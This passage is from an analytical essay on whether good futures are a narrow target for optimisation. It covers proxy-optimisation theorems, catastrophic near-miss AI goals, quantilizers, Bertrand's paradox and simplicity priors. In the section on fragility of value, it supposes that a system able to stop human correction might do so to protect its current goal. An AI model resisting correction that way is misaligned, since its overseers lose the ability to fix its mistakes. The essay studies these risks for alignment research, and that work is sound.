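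Even very accurate measurements of how health, freedom and friendship correlate would therefore answer only part of the question. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of the goods occur together, as the example of two coins that settle three components shows. Surveys can also exaggerate correlations, because a respondent in a cheerful mood may rate everything highly. Comparisons between people also differ from comparisons between futures. If all citizens of a country have the same legal freedoms, freedom can't correlate with health among them, even if a good government provides both. Comparing countries would help, but countries trade with one another and share much of their technology, so they aren't really independent samples of how a civilisation might turn out.

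Human goods seem to vary in how well they compensate for one another. Other friends can partly make up for one who moves away, but a strong heart can't make up for a failed liver. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression might have a level of well-being closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This example is plausible and counts against simply adding up the goods, but they don't measure the effect. The person's life also still has roughly average value, so the one missing component doesn't destroy nearly all of it.

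The threshold matters just as much. *Value is Fragile* predicts a future with almost nothing of worth, so its target includes even moderately good futures. The claim that this target is small therefore requires components whose absence removes almost all value. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a much higher threshold. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Under the distribution that defines those percentiles, 1 future in 10,000 is at least as good as a best feasible one, so a mostly great future needs at most 13.3 bits, however many components it has.

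They judge whether the target is narrow against a different baseline, in which humanity survives but people make no more serious effort than today to bring about the very best outcomes. They suggest calling the target narrow if fewer than 1% of those futures are mostly great. A 1% chance corresponds to 6.6 bits, which is about as unlikely as getting at least nine out of ten components right when each has an even chance.

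## Complex values, small targets and nearly right goals

The number of bits it takes to reach a good outcome doesn't determine the number it takes to describe what is good, or vice versa. Both numbers may be large for human values, and they are easy to confuse.

### Describing a target and hitting it

A random string of 20 binary digits has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being all zeros, which is 20 bits, even though the target "all zeros" takes only a few words to describe.

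Suppose someone tosses a coin for each string and puts the string in the target if it lands heads. The target contains about half of all strings, so hitting it takes about 1 bit of optimisation. But no pattern connects its members, so describing it takes a separate yes or no for every string, or about a million bits.

A long description therefore doesn't imply a small target. A target that contains a single string never needs a very long description, because writing out the string's 20 digits is enough.

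Description length matters more when a *goal* is drawn at random instead of an outcome. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, a random AI system is very unlikely to pursue human values because those values have a long description. Suppose that coin tosses determine the 1,000 binary digits of a program that states a system's goal. The chance of getting one particular program is then 1 in 2^1,000. This calculation measures improbability in bits, but its outcome space consists of goals instead of futures, and its baseline of random programs needs a separate defence.

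The calculation also counts only exact matches. If every goal that matched the first 30 digits led to a good future, drawing a suitable goal would take at most 30 bits. If a single wrong digit ruined the future, it would take all 1,000. So the length of the description doesn't show how improbable a suitable goal is unless we know how wrong a goal can be and still be good enough.

### Complexity and fragility

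The *complexity of value* thesis holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program that produces them is long. No short set of rules, on this view, captures everything people care about. LessWrong illustrates this with a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom and adventure. The list ends with "etc.", so it may be incomplete.

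The desire to survive explains much but not all of human behaviour. One hypothesis is that natural selection turned many separate pressures into separate drives, which people now follow for their own sake. If so, there is no reason to expect the drives to reduce to a single principle. But LessWrong also acknowledges that some of what people value may not be morally relevant, and that the relevant part might be simpler.

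The length of a description depends on the language. Frankena's list takes a few dozen words for a reader who already knows what love and beauty are, but a program that starts from the positions of atoms would have to define both. A translator between the two languages would shorten the program, but the translator would have to contain much of what people know about love and beauty.

The separate *fragility of value* thesis holds that leaving out or distorting a small part of human values can destroy most of an outcome's worth. LessWrong compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend.

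Complex things are not always fragile in this way. An uncompressed recording of a song takes up millions of bits, but changing one sound sample slightly makes no audible difference. The telephone number 1234567890 is simple, but a caller who gets one digit wrong still reaches the wrong person. The comparison illustrates what fragility would mean, but it is not evidence that human values are more like a telephone number than a recording.

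*Value is Fragile* supports the thesis mainly with examples. A mind that lacked only our dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. This is because most possible maximisers would explore only while it helped them find something better, then spend most of their time on the best option they had found. People, however, also want novelty for its own sake.

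Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of experience, each worth between 90 and 100 points an hour if we ignore novelty. A maximiser of points would spend every hour on the kind worth 100. Someone who picked at random each hour might average 95 and would have a very varied life without aiming for one. The maximiser would score 5 more points an hour by this measure but have no variety at all.

### When a nearly right goal is worse than none

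A buyer who chooses the best-coloured of many random cars can expect average safety if colour and safety are unrelated. If good paint uses up money that would otherwise have gone on brakes, the chosen car will probably be less safe than average. Similarly, a nearly right goal selects for most of what makes an outcome good, but it selects against the rest wherever they compete for the same resources.

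In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyse this competition mathematically. A state of the world has several attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them, so eventually the person can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An AI system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

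One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy includes only the first two, because they are easier to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the floors are zero, the system might move through the following states:

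| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility, because revenue and engagement are scarce and a small loss of diversity brings large gains in both. After the midway point, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

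Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The state would then not have been the best one for the proxy.

The paper's second theorem gives a condition under which the final state is bad, since the result so far doesn't establish that it is. The condition concerns the states that the available resources allow, ignoring the floors. For every level of utility, the set of those states that reach at least that level must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible with the available resources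 or undesirable.

If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is not guaranteed if the condition fails. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources used as it grows.

The recommender does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, although the paper presents it as a case that does. Each attribute uses resources equal to its square, which grows again below zero, so making diversity negative frees no resources. True utility therefore drops to 14.1 and stays there, however low the floors are.

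### Neth's alternative conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is happiness alone, optimising the proxy gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

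If every feasible state is equally likely under the baseline, about 42% of states have a total of at least 4.25. Perfect optimisation of happiness therefore scores only 1.3 bits on the true ranking, slightly less than the 1.44 bits a blind draw scores on average, even though it selects extremely strongly for happiness.

If beauty has no minimum, the loss can grow without limit. Reducing beauty from 0 to −10 frees just enough resources to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. A happiness optimiser would make this trade, and the total would fall to about −5.7.

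Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition to explain why optimising a proxy makes things worse in practice, because the theorem guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough. Suppose the world starts with 2 units of each attribute and both floors are zero. Compactness holds, but optimising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state reaches that level, and the feasible states extend to infinity when the floors are ignored. We could squeeze the total of happiness and beauty into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how states rank. The optimiser would do the same damage, but the condition would no longer hold.

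Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** in the starting state, some omitted attribute is above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state.

By the first theorem, optimising the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their floors. The result is therefore not the best possible under Minimal Balance, and worse than doing nothing under Actual Balance. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 units of each attribute, because a total of 6 is better than anything possible without beauty. It fails if the world starts with 2 of each.

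These conditions suit the argument from bits because they require only a ranking of outcomes, not exact utilities. Minimal Balance requires even less, since it depends only on which states are best. Neth supports it by comparing attributes to people bargaining over resources, where a fair agreement wouldn't leave everyone who was absent with nothing.

Actual Balance seems plausible for many familiar proxies. A university department might publish more papers by making each slightly less significant, but no number of worthless papers would be an improvement. For the future as a whole, though, the condition assumes much of what the fragility thesis claims, namely that losing one attribute can outweigh any gain in the others. The theorem shows what follows from that assumption, but not which human goods satisfy it.

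A loss may also fall short of a catastrophe. Optimising happiness in the example still leaves 64% of the best possible total, whereas *Value is Fragile* predicts a future with almost nothing of worth. Neth adds that his results concern the long run and do not show how quickly a proxy goes wrong. He also notes that a proxy can fail in other ways, such as by including every attribute but weighting them incorrectly.

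Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the system holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, so a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. In the second, a person revises the proxy as the world changes. If the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough, a proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources is certain to raise true utility for a while, after which the person can replace it.

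Both remedies require information that may be hard to get. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. He considers a less demanding strategy of stopping whenever things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that is difficult to judge if harm appears late or has several possible causes. When the strategy works, the person judging the results selects for goodness in a way the proxy does not.

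### Proxies that are wrong almost nowhere

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks whether mistakes much smaller than omitting a whole attribute can be just as harmful. In its model, researchers train an agent and deploy it only if its values pass a test of similarity to human values. The agent then optimises the world. With no power, it leaves the baseline distribution of outcomes unchanged, and as its power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the outcomes that score highest on the agent's own values.

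They call the agent's values *catastrophic* if this process brings expected human value down to the lowest level that any state has, for every starting distribution that includes every state and for every kind of optimiser that fits the definition. They also define partial catastrophes, in which expected human value ends up no higher than some chosen level.

Their first framework has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best imaginable). The test limits the share of states that the agent and the humans value differently. If the humans don't value every state equally and consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one disagreement, because the agent only has to give the worst state a value of 1.

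Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Ideally, both trains go straight. If one turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

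The agent is right about three of the four states, but a perfect optimiser of its values always causes a crash. We can follow what happens at lower levels of power with one of the paper's examples of an optimiser. It multiplies each state's baseline probability by e^(k × value), where k is its power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all four states are equally likely at first, the expected human value is as follows:

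| Power k | Optimising human values | Optimising the agent's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

With little optimisation power, the mistake lowers the score by about a tenth of a point compared with optimising the right values, and the result is nearly the same as with no optimisation. With a lot of power, the same mistake loses almost all the value. Setting the switches at random would cause a crash only a quarter of the time.

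If the humans consider some states perfect, a proxy must contain more mistakes to be catastrophic. It must be wrong about every perfect state, because otherwise an optimiser could choose one of them, and about at least one other state if the humans assign at least three different values. Having more perfect states therefore makes a catastrophic proxy easier to detect. But each added switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches and no perfect state, the test would have to allow fewer than one mistake in 1,048,576 settings.

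The second framework is continuous, and might represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test requires the agent's values to be within a chosen tolerance of human values almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass, however strict the tolerance and however small the permitted share of exceptions. In outline, they copy the human values and add a thin spike at the worst state, which makes it the best state for the agent.

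A thin spike is less contrived than it sounds, because with many dimensions it doesn't have to be thin in any one direction. Suppose that 20 numbers between 0 and 1 describe the world, and that the agent is wrong about every state within a distance of 0.5 from the centre. This region covers the full range along each axis through the centre, but it contains only about one state in 40 million, so a test of a million random states would probably miss it.

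The third framework returns to attributes, but now the agent's values increase with every attribute that humans care about. The agent can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Call a feasible state *efficient* if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible attribute levels are bounded, a proxy of this kind can push human value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state is that bad. (More exactly, the theorem also counts states on the boundary of what is feasible.)

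One of their examples is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals. Even some proxies that increase with both attributes lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

In the example of happiness and beauty, the worst efficient states are the two with only one attribute, each with a total of 4.25. A proxy that includes both attributes can therefore do as much damage as one that leaves beauty out, but no more. The state with neither attribute is worse, but an agent that values both would never choose it. In this third framework, total catastrophe is possible only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as not very natural.

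### Existence and likelihood

These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues say this explicitly, and add that the spiked proxy isn't particularly natural. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

The railway example shows how much this distribution matters. Suppose the agent misjudges exactly one of the four states, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. It ranks the crash highest only if the crash is the state it misjudges (1 chance in 4) and the random value is above 0.9 (1 chance in 10), so the probability is 1 in 40.

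With more states, random mistakes become far more dangerous. Suppose there are 20 switches, the best setting has a value of 0.9, and the agent misjudges 1 setting in 1,000 in the same random way. That makes about 1,049 misjudged settings, and the agent is practically certain to assign at least one of them a value above 0.9. A perfect optimiser would choose the one with the highest assigned value, which is unrelated to its true value. The result would be no better than picking a setting at random, even though the agent is right about 99.9% of them.

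In this example, strong optimisation for a nearly right goal is no more likely to produce a good outcome than picking a setting at random, so the argument from bits applies again. But this assumes that the agent's mistakes are random. If the agent misjudged only settings that were already quite good, its favourite would be quite good too.

### How fragile is value?

Machine learning gives a reason to doubt that the mistakes would be so harmful. Someone defining a human face by hand might forget the nostrils, and a face made from that definition would look very strange. But systems that learn from examples don't usually leave out whole features, and the faces they generate look convincing. Perhaps a system could learn human values in the same way, with small errors throughout instead of a missing component.

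One reply is that knowing a value is different from having it. A successful con artist understands what the victim wants, but uses that knowledge for something else. LessWrong makes a similar point about an imagined AI system that maximises paperclips. It need not disagree with people about what is morally right, because moral questions play no part in its choices. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky anticipates the suggestion that a very intelligent mind would notice that its goal was wrong and rewrite it. He answers that human values don't emerge in every possible mind, so it may have no reason to change its goal.

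This reply is persuasive about what intelligence alone guarantees, but it shifts the argument from fragility to motivation. If training can give a system an accurate understanding of human values, the complexity of those values is no longer the main obstacle, and the remaining question is whether training can also make the system act on them.

Another reply is that producing a typical face is different from finding the image that a network rates as the most face-like of all possible images. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange patterns unless they restrict the search. Similarly, a learned model of human values might rate ordinary situations accurately but give its highest rating to something bizarre. Defenders of learned values can answer that nobody has to search for the outcome the model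 rates highest, just as face generators work without searching for the most face-like image.

Much of this disagreement arises because fragility measures *sensitivity*, which is how much worse the outcome gets when a given process pursues a goal that has been changed in a given way. We can't say whether value is fragile without specifying both the change and the process. In the happiness and beauty example, a perfect optimiser that mistakenly gives happiness twice the weight of beauty still gets 97% of the best possible total, but one that leaves out beauty entirely gets 64%. The weaker optimisers of the railway agent's values show that the process matters too.

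It is also unclear which changes to a goal count as small. Two telephone numbers that differ by only one digit may belong to strangers on opposite sides of a country. Similarly, two goals that seem almost the same to a person might be far apart in a machine's representation, and two that seem very different might be close together.

The pessimistic conclusion is strongest if a single system optimises extremely hard, controls most of what happens, and keeps a fixed goal. If many people and systems influence the future, and people can still correct mistakes, the outcome depends on whether they correct them faster than the mistakes do damage. These corrections select for good outcomes, which weakens premise 2. But a system that can prevent people from correcting it might have a reason to do so, since a correction would interfere with its current goal.

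### Limiting the optimisation

Another response is to build systems that optimise less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, which Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions, such as the top 1%, instead of choosing the action that scores highest.

In the example with 20 switches, the agent misjudges 0.1% of the settings. Even if all these mistakes are in the 1% it ranks highest, they make up only a tenth of that group. A quantilizer therefore has at least a 90% chance of choosing a setting that it judges correctly, whereas a perfect optimiser almost always chooses a mistake.

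Choosing at random from the top 1 in 2^m actions, which is m bits of optimisation, can make any result at most 2^m times more probable than it is under the baseline. If a disaster has a baseline probability of 1 in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 in 1,024 actions causes it with a probability of at most about 1 in 1,000, even if the disaster ranks first under the quantilizer's goal. The risk can still accumulate, because 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

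The same limit applies to good results. A quantilizer that supplies at most 10 bits has at most about a 1 in a million chance of reaching a 30-bit target, even if its goal is exactly right. So it is useful only if fairly good actions are already reasonably common under its baseline. The actions a careful railway controller might take could be a good baseline, while random settings of a million switches would probably be a poor one.

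## Which outcomes count as equally likely

Premise 1 depends on a baseline, just as a quantilizer's safety does. Most of the examples so far gave every listed outcome the same probability. The usual justification is the *principle of indifference*, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. According to Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, the principle has worked well for coin tosses, gambling games and the physics of large numbers of particles. But there are often several ways to divide a situation into possibilities, and each gives a different answer.

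### Bertrand's chords

A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle. Here are three ways to answer.

1. Choose two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
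2. Choose a radius, choose a point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. The chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
3. Choose a point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

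Each method applies the principle of indifference to a different quantity. The physics primer *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* states the problem: "What is uniform in one variable is not uniform in the others!" For example, the second method puts as many midpoints within half a radius of the centre as it puts farther out, although the outer region has three times the area.

The three answers, 1.58, 1 and 2 bits, differ by at most one bit, but the gap grows as the target shrinks. If the chord has to pass within 1/1,024 of a radius from the centre, the first method gives 10.7 bits, the second 10 and the third 20. In a 20-dimensional ball, choosing points evenly by volume instead of by distance from the centre would multiply the bits needed to land within a given distance of the centre by 20.

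*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every answer from 0 to 1, not just these three, is consistent with the principle of indifference. On its account, the principle requires only that turning the circle makes no difference. Someone could meet this requirement by choosing a direction at random and always drawing the chord at the same distance from the centre. Every chord would be long if that distance were a quarter of the radius, and short if it were three quarters.

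### Three ways to count a bookshelf

The same problem arises with outcomes that people care about. Suppose ten books on a shelf are in alphabetical order in the morning, and the good outcome is that they are in order in the evening.

A forecaster could treat physical arrangements, descriptions or histories as the equally likely outcomes. Ten books can stand in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is alphabetical. A librarian might describe those orders as "in order", "nearly in order" or "jumbled", which gives three outcomes. If a visitor takes out one of the books and puts it back in one of the ten places, there are 100 possible histories, and in ten of them the book returns to its old place.

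| What gets equal probability | Share in order | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The librarian's three descriptions | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| Histories with one borrowing | 10/100 | 3.3 |
| Histories with two borrowings | 208/10,000 | 5.6 |
| Orders of the ten books | 1/3,628,800 | 21.8 |

After a few hundred borrowings of this kind, counting histories gives practically the same result as counting orders, because the visitors have shuffled the books. Counting orders is therefore a good approximation only for a very busy shelf. Counting arrangements of the shelf's atoms would give far more bits than any figure in the table, since almost none of those arrangements contain books.

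The Alignment Forum post *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* argues that people judge how likely an outcome is by considering the ways it could come about from the present situation, so the probability of a state should come from the probabilities of the histories that lead to it. This is sensible for a forecast, because the future starts from the present and not from a random arrangement.

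But we also have to decide how likely each history is. Suppose no visitor cares about the alphabet, but each has a 90% chance of putting the book back in the gap it left, because the gap is easy to see, and otherwise chooses one of the ten places at random. Each borrowing then leaves the order unchanged 91% of the time. After 20 borrowings, the books have at least a 15% chance of being in order, so finding them in order amounts to at most 2.7 bits.

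### Choosing a measure by symmetry

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to distinguish several problems that Bertrand's wording conflates. The other is to show that his problem has a single answer.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second route in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), where he imagines somebody tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. He thought intuition was a poor guide to which *events* are equally likely, so he applied indifference to *problems* instead. Bertrand did not specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes reasoned that if Bertrand's question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on any of these.

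The direction the observer faces makes no difference if the probability of a midpoint depends only on its distance r from the centre. The size of the circle makes no difference if the straws form the same pattern on a smaller circle inside the first. Together, these two conditions allow only distributions of the form

P(midpoint within r of the centre) = (r/R)^q,

where R is the circle's radius and q is a positive number. Long chords have their midpoints within R/2, so their probability is 2^−q, or q bits. The first of Bertrand's methods doesn't fit this formula. The second fits with q = 1 and the third with q = 2. The last condition is that a slightly displaced circle must show the same pattern, and only q = 1 satisfies it. Jaynes's answer is therefore 1/2.

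Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a circle 5 inches across. The lengths of the 128 chords they obtained closely matched the prediction. Jaynes attributes the match to their lack of skill. Any other distribution would vary from circle to circle, and people who can't reliably hit a circle can't control the straws precisely enough to produce that variation.

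Drory objects that the symmetries yield 1/2 only because Jaynes had already decided to toss straws. The experimenter could instead throw a dart with a straw attached, then turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. Moving the circle slightly would make the same dart mark the midpoint of a different chord. The condition about location now requires the darts to fall evenly over the area, so q is 2 and the answer is 1/4. Drory also gets 1/3 by having the experimenter spin a needle once to choose a point on the circumference and again to choose the chord's direction. He concludes that Jaynes's mathematics describes straw tossing, so the experiment could not show that straw tossing was the right interpretation of "at random".

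Despite this objection, symmetry is still useful where the process is familiar. A good shuffle makes every order of a pack of cards about equally likely, and Jaynes points out that people who see results that don't fit this conclude that the shuffle was bad. He also notes that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted the viscosity of gases from assumptions about equally possible cases, without any data on how often molecules have particular positions and speeds.

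Jaynes did not claim that his method always works, and he left open a problem about a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The problem is to find the probability that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine. If every share of wine between 1/2 and 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem specifies too little for any distribution to respect all its symmetries. The future of civilisation looks more like this problem than like the straws, because nobody has identified changes to the starting conditions that would leave the forecasting problem the same.

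### Frequencies and explanations

Jaynes quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who held that the right distribution for such problems is "a question of fact" about how somebody throws the needles. On this view, a forecaster should run the process many times and count the outcomes. The count would reveal sticky dials or careful borrowers, and premise 3 would hold automatically because the baseline would come from the process.

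However, counting can't establish very large numbers of bits. If a result never appears in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 128 trials without a success, k is probably at least 5.4 bits, and after a million it is probably at least 18.3. This method doesn't work for the future of civilisation, which happens only once.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference only to the quantities that explain the others. Suppose a drive of 100 kilometres took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it took less than an hour and a half. If all average speeds between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour are equally likely, the chance is 67%. Huemer's rule gives the second answer, because the speed explains the duration. In the shelf example, the rule means counting histories rather than orders,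 because the borrowings explain the order of the books.

It is not always clear which quantity is more basic. If a driver has to arrive at noon and chooses a speed to suit the time available, the duration explains the speed. Even when the basic quantities are clear, k depends on how they lead to good or bad outcomes. We can work that out for the shelf by counting, but for a civilisation it is most of what the forecaster wanted to find out.

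### Simplicity priors

Another approach gives simple hypotheses more probability than complicated ones. Everitt and colleagues' prior, for example, is based on the length K of the shortest program that produces each function. K depends on which computer runs the program. The computer has to be a *universal machine*, which can imitate any other computer when given a suitable translator program.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

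|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

There is one translator for each direction, and the constant is the length of the longer one. A similar rule holds for probabilities. As *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) explains, a universal distribution gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other distribution of the same general kind gives it. The fraction depends on the two distributions but not on the string.

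The theorem puts no limit on the size of c, so it doesn't protect any particular hypothesis. Let x be a program that states a system's goal, and suppose that coin tosses determine the digits of the input to the machine. Starting from an ordinary universal machine U, we can build two others:

- Machine A prints x if the first digit is 0. If the first digit is 1, it runs the remaining digits on U. The probability of x is now at least 1/2.
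- Machine B runs the remaining digits on U if the first digit is 1, but prints nothing if the result would be x. It prints x only if the input begins with 1,000 zeros and the digits after them would produce x on U. The probability of x is now at most 2^−1,000.

Both machines are universal if B also runs every other program that follows the 1,000 zeros, and neither makes any other string more than 1 bit harder to produce than it was on U. Cross and colleagues mention this freedom to choose a machine as an obstacle to estimating how often training would produce a catastrophic proxy. They cite evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but a forecaster would also need to know which machine's measure of simplicity a given training process follows.

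The theorem is more helpful when k is much larger than c. If a target needs 5,000 bits on one machine and the translators take 300, it needs at least 4,700 on the other. If it needs only 30 bits on the first machine, it might need almost none on the second. The theorem also helps when there is plenty of evidence. Two forecasters who use different machines initially differ by a limited number of bits, so enough observations can outweigh the difference. With little relevant evidence, the choice of machine can still strongly affect their forecasts.

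Human values are a difficult case because a translator between a language of atoms and one with words for love and beauty would be very long. So c could be nearly as large as the description length the forecaster is trying to measure.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to give contrived machines such as A and B little weight and average over the rest. He let universal computers imitate one another at random, so that those that are hard to imitate would rarely come up and the long-run frequencies could serve as weights. He proved that no stable set of weights exists for the collection of all universal computers. The reason suggested to him that every other attempt to remove the constants must also fail, although restricting the collection can reduce the dependence on the choice of computer in some cases.

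### Do most measures agree?

One could respond that the exact measure doesn't matter, because good outcomes are rare under nearly all measures. People who study AI risk debated this online in 2026, when discussing the argument that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so a superintelligent system would probably have some other goal.

The writer who opened the debate used Bertrand's paradox to argue that "random" has no meaning until we know something about the process that generates the result. The writer compared choosing a measure to choosing a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A commenter replied that there are many ways to measure the space of minds, and almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The writer answered that this was itself a counting argument and had the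 same weakness, because "almost none" requires a measure over those ways of measuring.

A recent exchange about Bertrand's chords shows exactly where the weakness lies. In 2014 Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed averaging over every possible way of tossing the straw. Shackel objected that this needs a probability distribution over probability distributions. There are infinitely many of these, they give conflicting answers, and averaging again to choose among them leads to a regress.

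Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replies with a theorem. Suppose we cut a line into equal pieces and assign weights to the possible distributions over it. If rearranging the pieces doesn't change the weights, the average distribution is uniform, however the weights are otherwise chosen. This stops the regress, but only after we have decided which pieces are equal.

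Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that averaging can't determine which notion of size to use. No set of weights can stay the same both when we rearrange equal pieces and when we stretch some pieces and shrink others. Rearranging forces the average to be uniform, with half the probability on the first half of the line. If we then squeeze that half into the first quarter, the first quarter holds half the probability, so the average is no longer uniform. He concludes that the notion of size has to come from the physical set-up. The average of Bertrand's three answers is 13/36, but Sassoli de Bianchi regards this as the answer to a different problem, in which somebody first chooses at random among three kinds of tossing.

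So the claim that almost every measure makes the target small is not well defined. The commenter's better argument was that good goals become common only if somebody builds a lot of specific information into the measure. The rule about universal distributions supports this. Suppose a simplicity prior gives a target a probability of 2^−k, and a computable process follows a rule that takes d bits to state. The process then reaches the target with probability at most 2^(d−k), up to a constant factor. If k is 1,000 and d is 300, that probability is at most about 2^−700. This bound holds for every such process, so it doesn't require counting measures.

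If the target is small under simple measures, simple processes are unlikely to reach it, but the processes that matter most here aren't simple. Training an AI system on an enormous amount of human writing takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, and so does a society of billions of people with opinions about what is good. Because these descriptions are so long, the target's size under simple measures doesn't determine how often these processes reach it. They may still miss it, since the extra information could be irrelevant or have the wrong effect.

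The two sides of the debate were closer on this point than they first appeared. The commenter offered illustrative numbers, admittedly the first that came to mind. A network with random settings had a vanishingly small chance of being friendly, but the chance rose to about 20% after training on human data and perhaps 50% after further training. On these numbers, whether a network is friendly depends almost entirely on what training does. The writer accepted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the more the measure differs from how people actually train such systems. The writer suggested that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs. Critics of counting arguments make a similar point about neural networks that fit their training data without generalising.

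The commenter also proposed an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anybody who would take the bet has at least some idea of the probability, so refusing to choose a measure doesn't remove the need for a forecast. But if a person values money in proportion to its amount, taking the bet only commits them to believing that the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion.

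Agreement among measures is therefore weak evidence if they all leave out the same facts. Alphabetical order on the bookshelf is very rare whether we count the orders of the books, the orders of their pages or the arrangements of their atoms. These measures agree because none of them includes the fact that the shelf was in order that morning, and more measures with the same omission would add no evidence. Agreement among measures that each fit what we know about the process would be much stronger evidence, although even then a single plausible measure that disagreed could dominate the forecast.

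### When the measure includes the selector

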